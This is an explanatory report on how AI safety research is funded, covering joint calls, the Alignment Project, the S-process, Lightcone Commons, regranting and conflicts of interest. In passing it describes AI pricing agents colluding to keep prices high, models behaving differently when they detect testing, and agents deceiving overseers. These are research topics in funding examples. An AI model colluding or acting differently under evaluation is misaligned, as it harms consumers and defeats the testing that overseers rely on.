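In June 2026, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, ARIA and Google.org (Google's charitable arm) announced a joint call of up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI agents (Google DeepMind, *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research*, 2026). For example, if a thousand shops let AI agents set their prices, the agents might together learn to keep prices high even if each one passed its own safety test. The funders want researchers to build realistic test environments, study how groups of agents behave, attack the systems that agents use to identify and trust each other, and find ways to monitor large numbers of agents.

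The three papers behind the call show that the partners came to this subject for different reasons. Google DeepMind's paper is about very capable AI emerging from a network of weaker systems instead of a single model. The Cooperative AI Foundation's is about new kinds of failure, such as collusion and conflict. ARIA's is more hopeful and is about infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts without an intermediary. The partners could still write one call because all three need to know how agents behave in groups.

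Schmidt Sciences manages the applications, but one or more of the partners fund each award and may add their own conditions. Applicants could ask for grants in one of two tiers, up to $300,000 or from $300,000 to $1 million. The full budget would cover ten grants of $1 million or 33 of $300,000. Reviewers also ask whether a "market, coordination, or incentive failure" makes companies unlikely to solve the problem themselves, a sensible way to avoid funding work that would happen anyway. Decisions were due in autumn 2026, but no list of awards seems to have appeared by early December.

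The Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures issued a joint call, *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, offering around $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI development safe. For example, such a country might verify an agreement between the United States and China, or use its place in the chip supply chain as leverage.

Unlike these calls, the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund has rival developers contributing through their industry body to research on problems they share. It began in October 2023 with over $10 million from the developers and several philanthropic partners. The remaining money is for narrow, urgent projects. The Alignment Project is now much larger. Some of the same companies fund it, but a government institute chooses which projects to support.

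The members of Humanity AI, a coalition of American foundations, are mainly concerned with how AI affects society now and who gets to shape it. The first grants from their shared fund total less than 4% of the $500 million they pledged, so the pledge is a poor guide to how much they have pooled so far.

### Do funders pool only for narrow problems?

These programmes suggest the hypothesis that funders pool money when they agree on a narrow problem, even if they define safety differently, and rarely pool it across the divide between AI ethics and catastrophic risk.

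CIFAR's grants fit both parts well. In February 2026 it announced its four alignment projects with the international coalition. The next month it announced over $1 million for eight sociotechnical projects funded through its own programme. The sums were similar and CIFAR called both sets of projects AI safety, but only the alignment projects were part of an international fund. This is only one example, though, and CIFAR may just not have been invited to join a coalition on sociotechnical research.

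Funders with similar outlooks can pool money for a broad programme, though agreement on a narrow problem helps when their outlooks differ. Through Humanity AI, ten foundations agreed to support work on labour markets, schools and elections. They seem to share the view that AI should serve people and that the public should have more say in it. Astralis likewise pools money from more than a dozen donors without limiting it to a single research question.

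The clearest example of public funding that addresses both present and future harms is the UK's Systemic AI Safety Grants, whose definition of safety covered both. AISI ran the programme in 2024 with two other public funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council and Innovate UK, according to C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice from a data science centre at Cambridge. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 projects with up to £200,000 each, so the first round cost at most £4 million. Singapore's 2025 call, also publicly funded, included themes on both discrimination and alignment.

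Ministers can tell public bodies in one country to work together, and research councils, unlike independent foundations, don't have to persuade donors or trustees who think extinction is a fantasy or bias is a distraction. Some funders support work on both sides of this disagreement on their own. The Packard Foundation belongs to Humanity AI and has also paid for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, but through separate grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a Fairness Track beside its main one, though its money comes from donors who are mainly concerned with survival.

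The second part of the hypothesis therefore holds up fairly well for independent funders in these few cases. But the cases don't include any pools that funders discussed and then abandoned. Abandoned pools would show whether funders on the two sides tried to agree and failed, or never tried.

Funders can also support the same organisation without sharing a budget or a selection process, as in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. None of them has to accept another's definition of AI safety, and the arrangement can continue if one of them leaves.

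### One grant, four times the size

The Alignment Project started with £15 million (about $20 million), which was large by the standards of the field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight research in the previous year. This category is much narrower than the totals Coefficient Giving publishes, but it is close to what the Alignment Project funds.

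A year later, Coefficient granted Resolution $160 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's total of £27 million (about $36 million) and over 250 times the project's average grant. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Resolution wants to use AI to automate much of the theoretical work on alignment, so it expects to spend heavily on computing as well as salaries.

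Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise money from several sources later. It also has a small budget for alignment research grants to other groups.

The smaller fund is still useful. Sixty teams can try 60 ideas, most of which one organisation would never try, and the fund can support researchers, such as a university economist, who may not want to leave for a start-up. But its size limits how much it can coordinate. Even if all 16 backers of the Alignment Project agreed on everything, one decision by a funder outside the coalition could change the balance of alignment research more than all their grants together.

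### Company money

Critics of company influence can point out that AI developers helped pay for a fund that studies the dangers of their products. OpenAI's promise not to interfere addresses the most obvious form of that influence, a company picking its favourite projects. OpenAI also said it wanted research it doesn't control because its own methods might stop working as models improve, and independent teams would then need ideas that didn't depend on those methods.

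This promise doesn't address less direct forms of influence. AISI could avoid projects that would embarrass companies if it hopes they will contribute to a later round. Grantees who rely on free credits for a company's models may hesitate to criticise that company. The fund's subject also suits the companies, which have commercial reasons to want obedient models. A fund for research on how to slow AI development, or on who should be liable when a model hurts someone, might have attracted fewer of them.

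None of this shows that company money changed a grant. AISI could make this easier to check by publishing which backer paid for each project and on what conditions. It would be even more reassuring if grantees published results that a contributor plainly disliked.

### One committee's taste

A pooled fund can also give one group's blind spots more influence, because an unusual idea that a researcher could have taken to 16 separate funders may be considered only once.

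UK AISI acknowledged this risk in its research agenda, explaining that some areas had far more detailed questions than others largely because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. Many of the alignment questions, for instance, concerned debate and other ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. AISI asked readers not to treat the difference in detail as a ranking and welcomed proposals on other topics. The winning projects came from fields as different as economics and physics, which suggests that the invitation was sincere.

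UK AISI lists seven advisers who guide the fund's direction, including a cryptographer, a psychologist and the head of Redwood Research. Another, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, which won a grant for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Advising on a fund's direction is different from choosing its grants, and in a small field the best advisers will often have links to good applicants. But AISI's announcement doesn't explain how it handled Bengio's link to LawZero, and it could easily have said whether anyone stepped aside.

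A subtler problem is that the same people move between funders and grantees. Irving helped to review the Alignment Project's applications and now leads Resolution. However good his judgement is, both programmes have depended heavily on it, so they may be less independent than a list of funders suggests.

### Slow decisions

AISI planned to tell applicants the result between 5 and 19 November 2025, eight to ten weeks after the deadline. It announced the awards on 20 February 2026, more than 23 weeks after the deadline. Some applicants may have heard earlier, and AISI probably spent part of that time finding the extra £12 million. Grantees are normally paid monthly, after they have done the work, which is hard on a small group without savings.

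Coefficient Giving confirmed the Resolution grant six weeks after their first conversation. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the person who investigated it. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. A coalition would struggle to move that quickly if every member had to score the applications.

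Joint funding can take less than half a year. Astralis and Macroscopic ask for an initial application that takes under an hour, and expect to make a final decision within eight weeks. But their very large grants need only one extra signature, which is a weak check, and the Alignment Project's slower process at least gave every applicant the same criteria and deadline.

### A clearinghouse for audits

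Companies could also pay into a common fund for testing. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes one for the United States. Developers now either test their own models or choose the firm that tests them, so an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the next contract.

Under the proposal, companies that joined would pay fees to a federal clearinghouse, which would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit the firms that met them, and assign a firm to each audit. The industry would still fund the audits, but a company couldn't reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, compare this with accounting, where an independent board with government oversight accredits the firms that audit public companies. The White House accord also calls for an external auditor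 but doesn't specify who would choose it.

The scheme has two weaknesses. Joining is voluntary, so a company that expects bad results can stay out unless customers, insurers or the law give it a strong reason to join. The clearinghouse would also be under direct government oversight, even though Garcia and Siegel Singh worry that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more exposed to partisan pressure. Congress would have to protect it from the kind of interference that critics already fear at CAISSI.

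Neutral assignment protects the result of a test from the company's influence, but someone still has to choose the test.

### Results on the four signs

The Alignment Project has the best evidence of filling a funding gap. It found about 100 promising proposals, didn't have enough money for them, and raised more. Nobody knows how many of the 60 proposals it funded would have found money elsewhere. The 41 shortlisted proposals that didn't get a grant offer a rough comparison. If most of them went ahead with other funding, the fund filled less of a gap than it seems to have.

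| Programme | Gaps | Duplicated work | Records that can't be compared | Separate communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Paid for more alignment research, but nothing outside that scope | One application could reach many backers | Names its grantees, though partners also announce some of the grants | Brought in economists and mathematicians, but not researchers on bias |
| Multi-agent call | Targets a subject that few lists of AI risks discuss | Could replace several separate calls | No awards to record yet | Open to many disciplines, with no results yet |
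| AI Safety Fund | Aims its remaining money at urgent bottlenecks | Lets developers fund shared problems once | Little effect | Connects rival companies with outside researchers |
| Humanity AI | Supports work that catastrophic-risk funders often exclude | Its shared fund could save foundations from reviewing the same proposals | The pledge is far larger than the grants made from the shared fund | Connects foundations with similar concerns |
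| Systemic AI Safety Grants | Covered the systems around AI models | Three public bodies shared one programme | Used a much broader definition than AISI's later programmes | Open to work on both present and future harms |

Joint calls probably avoid only a modest amount of duplicated work. Schmidt Sciences belongs to both the Alignment Project and the multi-agent call, and also runs its own call on trustworthy AI. A researcher who studies whether AI agents deceive their overseers could reasonably have applied to all three, and each call would have needed its own reviewers. The partners could reduce this duplication by forwarding strong proposals that don't quite fit one call to another, along with the reviews, if the applicants agree.

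Pooled funding has done least to bring together researchers on ethics and those on alignment. Mathematicians and economists can now meet through the Alignment Project, but someone who studies biased hiring has no obvious reason to apply. Singapore's call went further than any programme in the table by funding joint projects between technical experts and social scientists.

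## Sharing decisions among donors who disagree

Partners in a joint call have to agree at least on what it will pay for, but some donors coordinate without agreeing even on that. They share information about applicants or rely on the same people to judge them, but each donor decides where their own money goes. The most elaborate arrangement of this kind is the *S-process*, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses to advise its donors. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in July 2026, adapted it for anyone who gives at least $100,000 a year.

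### How the S-process works

The "S" stands for "simulation". According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations*, Jaan Tallinn developed the process with the AI researcher Andrew Critch and with Oliver Habryka, who runs the non-profit Lightcone Infrastructure. A round goes roughly like this:

1. *Recommenders* read the applications. For each applicant, a recommender enters a curve showing how much value they see in each further dollar. The curve normally falls, because the first $100,000 might pay for an essential researcher and the next $100,000 for something less important.
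2. The recommenders meet several times, discuss their evaluations and revise their curves. They choose what to discuss by approval voting, in which everyone can vote for as many topics as they like.
3. The funder enters similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much value they see in letting each one direct another dollar.
4. A program works out where the money would go. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, describes everyone taking turns to give to the best opportunity left on their own curves.
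5. The funder can adjust the results and makes the final decision.

Suppose a donor has $300,000 and two recommenders, Ruth, who takes the broad view of AI safety, and Omar, who takes the catastrophic-risk view. The applicants are the Canadian pair with their hiring audit, a team that tests whether chatbots can help make weapons, and a team building a tool that detects when a model behaves differently because someone is testing it. Both recommenders like the tool, since a biased model or a dangerous one could pass a test by changing its behavior. The table shows how Ruth and Omar score each dollar of an applicant's first and second $100,000.

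| Recommender | Hiring audit | Detection tool | Weapons tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 9, then 4 | 6, then 3 | 1, then 0 |
| Omar | 1, then 0 | 6, then 3 | 9, then 5 |

If the donor trusts them equally, each directs $150,000. Ruth's first $100,000 goes to the audit and Omar's to the weapons tests. The tool is then the best remaining option for both, so each gives it $50,000. Other weights produce these results:

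| Ruth directs | Omar directs | Hiring audit | Detection tool | Weapons tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $150,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $100,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| $60,000 | $240,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 | $140,000 |
| $240,000 | $60,000 | $140,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 |

Giving Omar twice as much as Ruth makes no difference to the applicants, because Omar then pays for the whole tool and Ruth can still pay for the audit. The audit loses money only when Ruth directs less than $100,000. (In a real round the donor's trust in each recommender can also fall with each further dollar, so the shares aren't fixed in advance.)

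Ruth and Omar don't have to agree on what AI safety is. They don't need a common scale either, because the program compares Ruth's scores only with Ruth's other scores, and Omar's only with Omar's. So nobody has to decide how many unfair rejections are as bad as a death, as they would if they ranked all the projects in a single list. But the donor still has to decide how much to trust each of them, and will probably trust the one whose idea of safety is closer to the donor's own more.

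Averaging the scores would give different results. If the donor had only $100,000, Ruth would give $50,000 to the audit and Omar would give $50,000 to the weapons tests. With averaging, the tool would get all $100,000, because its average score is 6 and the others average 5 each. The Survival and Flourishing Fund partly combines the two methods. Alongside its real recommenders, it uses a simulated "Synthetic Mean Recommender" that averages everyone's curves.

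### What the process has funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) says that the process generally favours projects that at least one recommender is excited about, rather than projects that excite every recommender. That year the fund recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute, although two recommenders publicly disendorsed the grant. In 2025 it recommended $170,000 for Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell University. All of that money came from recommenders on the Fairness Track. The amounts from the other two tracks and the simulated average were zero, so a committee that needed a majority might well have rejected the grant.

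Including recommenders with a different view doesn't guarantee that they will direct much money. Fairness Track recommenders directed 12% of the total in 2024 and 5% in 2025. The fund had expected the Fairness and Freedom Tracks to direct $2 million to $4 million each in 2025, but the Fairness Track directed $1.8 million and the Freedom Track directed $14 million. The published totals don't show whether Tallinn trusted the Fairness Track less or its recommenders saw little value in spending more.

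### Splitting the bill

The S-process started with a few donors, while Lightcone Commons is meant for many. In *The commons without the tragedy*, Lightcone Commons says it is trying to solve the problem that donors want to be last to back a good charity, whereas investors want to be first to back a good company. If somebody else pays for the charity, donors have more money left for the things only they care about.

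Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, proposes that donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving in that round. Suppose one donor is giving $200,000 and another $100,000. The larger donor wants a project to get $90,000, but the smaller one thinks $60,000 is enough. They split the first $60,000 two to one, with the larger donor paying $40,000 and the smaller one $20,000. The larger donor then pays the remaining $30,000 alone.

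This rule can reward people who hide what they want. Suppose Ruth and Omar have $200,000 each. If both are honest, they split the cost of the tool, which leaves $150,000 each for the audit and the weapons tests. If Omar pretends not to care about the tool, Ruth pays for all of it. The weapons tests then get $200,000 and the audit only $100,000.

Mowshowitz, who has taken part in four Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds, acknowledges that people can game the system somewhat, but thinks it would be obvious if they did. The fund also shuts out people who try. That is a reasonable defence in a small group whose members read each other's notes. Habryka expects more evaluators to restrict who can see their work if many funders join the platform, which may weaken this defence.

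Lightcone Commons gives no donor a veto over another's grants. A donor who thinks research on bias isn't AI safety can refuse to fund the hiring audit but can't stop others from funding it. Funders can see the applications and most evaluations before they commit any money. They must pay within two months of committing, or Lightcone bars them from future rounds.

Habryka dropped the separate tracks because they seemed too opinionated for neutral infrastructure. But without a Fairness Track, applicants like the Canadian pair depend more on who the evaluators (Lightcone's name for recommenders) are. Habryka selects them unless a funder brings their own. The seven confirmed in July included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Mowshowitz. None of the seven is known mainly for work on bias.

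A foundation concerned about discrimination could fix this fairly easily by setting up a themed fund and bringing an evaluator who knows the subject. Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, for example, invites applications to a themed fund sponsored by the non-profit Ought, and also enters them in the standard round.

### Regrantors, fast funds and advisers

*Regranting* is a simpler arrangement, in which a donor gives a budget to someone they trust, who then makes grants without asking a committee. Manifund's regrantors work this way, and Manifund publishes the grants on its platform. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025, averaging roughly $26,000, and can complete one within days.

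Lightcone Commons links a form of regranting to its main rounds. If a "direct grantor" gives a project $10,000 immediately, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. The grantor can therefore support a project early and lose the money only if the other participants don't want to fund it.

JueYan Zhang founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to pool money from several donors and fill urgent gaps quickly. Its donors give up more control than donors in the S-process do, but they don't have to assess dozens of applicants. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises donors and leaves the decisions to them, though they can also pay into its own funds.

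| Arrangement | Shared information | Shared judgement | Shared money |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-process | Recommenders' scores and notes | Donors choose how far to follow each recommender | Donors can fund the same projects from separate budgets |
| Lightcone Commons | Applications and most evaluations | Donors can follow evaluators or choose for themselves | Donors split the cost of projects they both want |
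| Regranting at Manifund | Anyone can see the grants | One regrantor decides | A regrantor may spend several donors' money |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | Not its main purpose | Donors rely on the fund | Donors pay into one fund |
| Longview Philanthropy | Reports for donors and prospective donors | Many donors use the same advisers | Only in Longview's own funds |

### When the grantee does the coordinating

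FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety and runs workshops, obtained more than $30 million in commitments for 2025, although none of these arrangements linked all its main funders. Those funders included Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown, and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes plans to double a team of 15 researchers, support at least 20 fellows a year, and start a group for technical questions in AI governance.

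FAR.AI expects varied funding to protect its independence and help it survive if one source dries up. This is plausible, but the announcement doesn't give each funder's share. If one funder provided $25 million, losing that funder could still be a disaster. The new governance group plans to develop ways to verify AI developers' safety claims, and some of those developers contribute to the AI Safety Fund. Having other funders should make it easier for FAR.AI to publish results that the developers dislike.

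The main burden of having five funders is staff time, because someone has to explain the organisation to each one, meet five sets of conditions and keep the budgets consistent. If each funder took 100 hours a year, the total would be 500 hours, or about a quarter of one person's working year. An organisation with $30 million can easily spare that time, but it is too much for two researchers looking for $50,000.

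Some support also depends on the recipient raising money elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000 for FAR.AI in 2025, but $719,000 of that was a pledge to match outside donations. About three-quarters of the total came from the simulated average, which suggests that many recommenders valued FAR.AI without putting it first, as with the detection tool in the example.

### The effort of applying

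A Survival and Flourishing Fund round takes six to eight months. To guarantee consideration, applicants must first get a "speculation grant", an advance from someone the fund trusts to pick good projects early. The fund usually pays these grants within a month of approval, which helps with the wait, but applicants who don't get one will probably never reach the recommenders.

Lightcone Commons no longer requires such a grant. Its application covers the work, the use of the money, the people involved and the logistics. Applicants can edit it after submitting it, and Lightcone also imports applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the platform Grantmaking.ai. When a commenter complained that applicants might wait up to five months for a decision, Habryka replied that after the first round the average wait would be about two months, and that it might fall to two or three weeks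 if rounds became monthly.

A short application form saves time but may make applicants' reputations more important. *Launching Lightspeed Grants*, which announced an earlier Lightcone programme, says the organisers chose evaluators partly because their networks included applicants and referees. These evaluators can check a claim with a phone call, but they may not know anyone who has worked with an applicant outside their networks, such as a sociologist in Canada.

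Legal restrictions can matter more than the form. Habryka warned that grants to people in India were nearly impossible to make. An Indian reader suggested paying for research as a service instead of making a charitable grant, and Habryka agreed to look into it.

### Conflicts of interest

The people who know a small field well enough to judge applications often work for the applicants. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, whose president, Soares, was a recommender on the fund's Main Track. About 97% of this came from the Freedom Track, on which Soares didn't serve. In an earlier round, recommenders declared their conflicts of interest and the group voted on them. Recommenders with a conflict could answer questions about the organisation but couldn't direct money to it.

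This prevents people from funding themselves, but not from favouring colleagues who may judge their own applications next year. Three of the 12 recommenders in 2025 chose to remain anonymous, so outsiders can't check their connections.

Habryka runs Lightcone Commons, recruits its evaluators and evaluates applications, which is an unusual number of roles for one person. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the platform. Donors have some protection because they can ignore Habryka's recommendations, bring their own evaluators or leave. Habryka also plans to publish the code so that others can run their own version.

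Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, which may attract better evaluators but also gives them a reason to recommend what donors already like. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz worries that taking part could damage evaluators' "epistemic environment", though this hasn't happened at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. For example, people who want grants might stop telling evaluators when the evaluators are wrong.

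Evaluators may also be raising money for their own projects. *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses Lightcone Commons and includes an appeal for $650,000 for Balsa Research, a group Mowshowitz helped create that wants to reform American shipping law. This interest was completely open, so donors can allow for it fairly easily. Lightcone could make other connections equally visible by listing each evaluator's ties beside their recommendations.

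### The same donors behind several funds

Tallinn pays for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, and Dustin Moskovitz is Coefficient Giving's main donor. They were also the largest named donors to Lightcone's first round. In July Tallinn planned to give $10 million and Moskovitz about $5 million, together around three-fifths of the money Habryka listed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has also supported organisations that advise donors or make grants. In 2024 it recommended $522,000 for Longview, $90,000 for Manifund and $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund then joined Lightcone's first round as a funder.

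An applicant with money from three of these funds may therefore be less secure than they appear. *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (Shapira, 2026) describes Tallinn as one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, so a fall in Anthropic's share price could affect several funds at once.

Both platforms have tried to bring in other donors. Tallinn made the $10 million conditional on Lightcone raising another $10 million elsewhere, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered 28% of its 2025 recommendations as matching pledges. But a match helps only if it attracts money that wouldn't have come anyway. One commenter pointed out that it would be odd to count Coefficient Giving's money as a match for Moskovitz's own donations through Lightcone. Habryka now wants evaluators to treat a match like any other evidence about a grant's value. Mowshowitz expects the Anthropic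 and OpenAI share sales to bring new donors, which would make the funds less dependent on these two people but no less dependent on AI shares.

### Effects on fragmentation

These arrangements work best at filling gaps that at least one trusted person notices. The Cornell grant, for example, didn't require the other recommenders to call the work AI safety. The arrangements work less well when nobody in the group understands a problem, which may be more likely at Lightcone Commons without the Fairness Track. Regranting can reach small projects, but regrantors find it easiest to fund people they already know.

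Lightcone Commons could reduce duplicated work more than the other arrangements, because several funders can read the same application and evaluations. So far, however, it has also added another grant process. Mowshowitz and Soares have judged applications for both Lightcone and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Tallinn is a major donor to both, so a shared application is an obvious next step.

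These arrangements have a mixed effect on funding records. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes how much each track recommended for each applicant, which is unusually good evidence of where its evaluators disagreed. Manifund is even more open about individual grants, while Longview shares its full reports only with donors. When donors split a project's cost, the same grant can also appear in several funders' lists, so Lightcone would need to publish each project's total along with each donor's share.

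The Survival and Flourishing Fund has done the most to bring together people who define AI safety differently, by having them assess the same applications. But this connects a dozen recommenders, not the researchers they fund, and Lightcone has made discussion between evaluators optional. Foundations concerned with AI's present effects still mostly work outside these shared processes. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* invites American projects led by communities such as workers, students and artists, and none of Humanity AI's ten foundations was among the named funders of Lightcone's first round. Any of these foundations could join a later round with its own evaluator and pay only for the projects it wanted.
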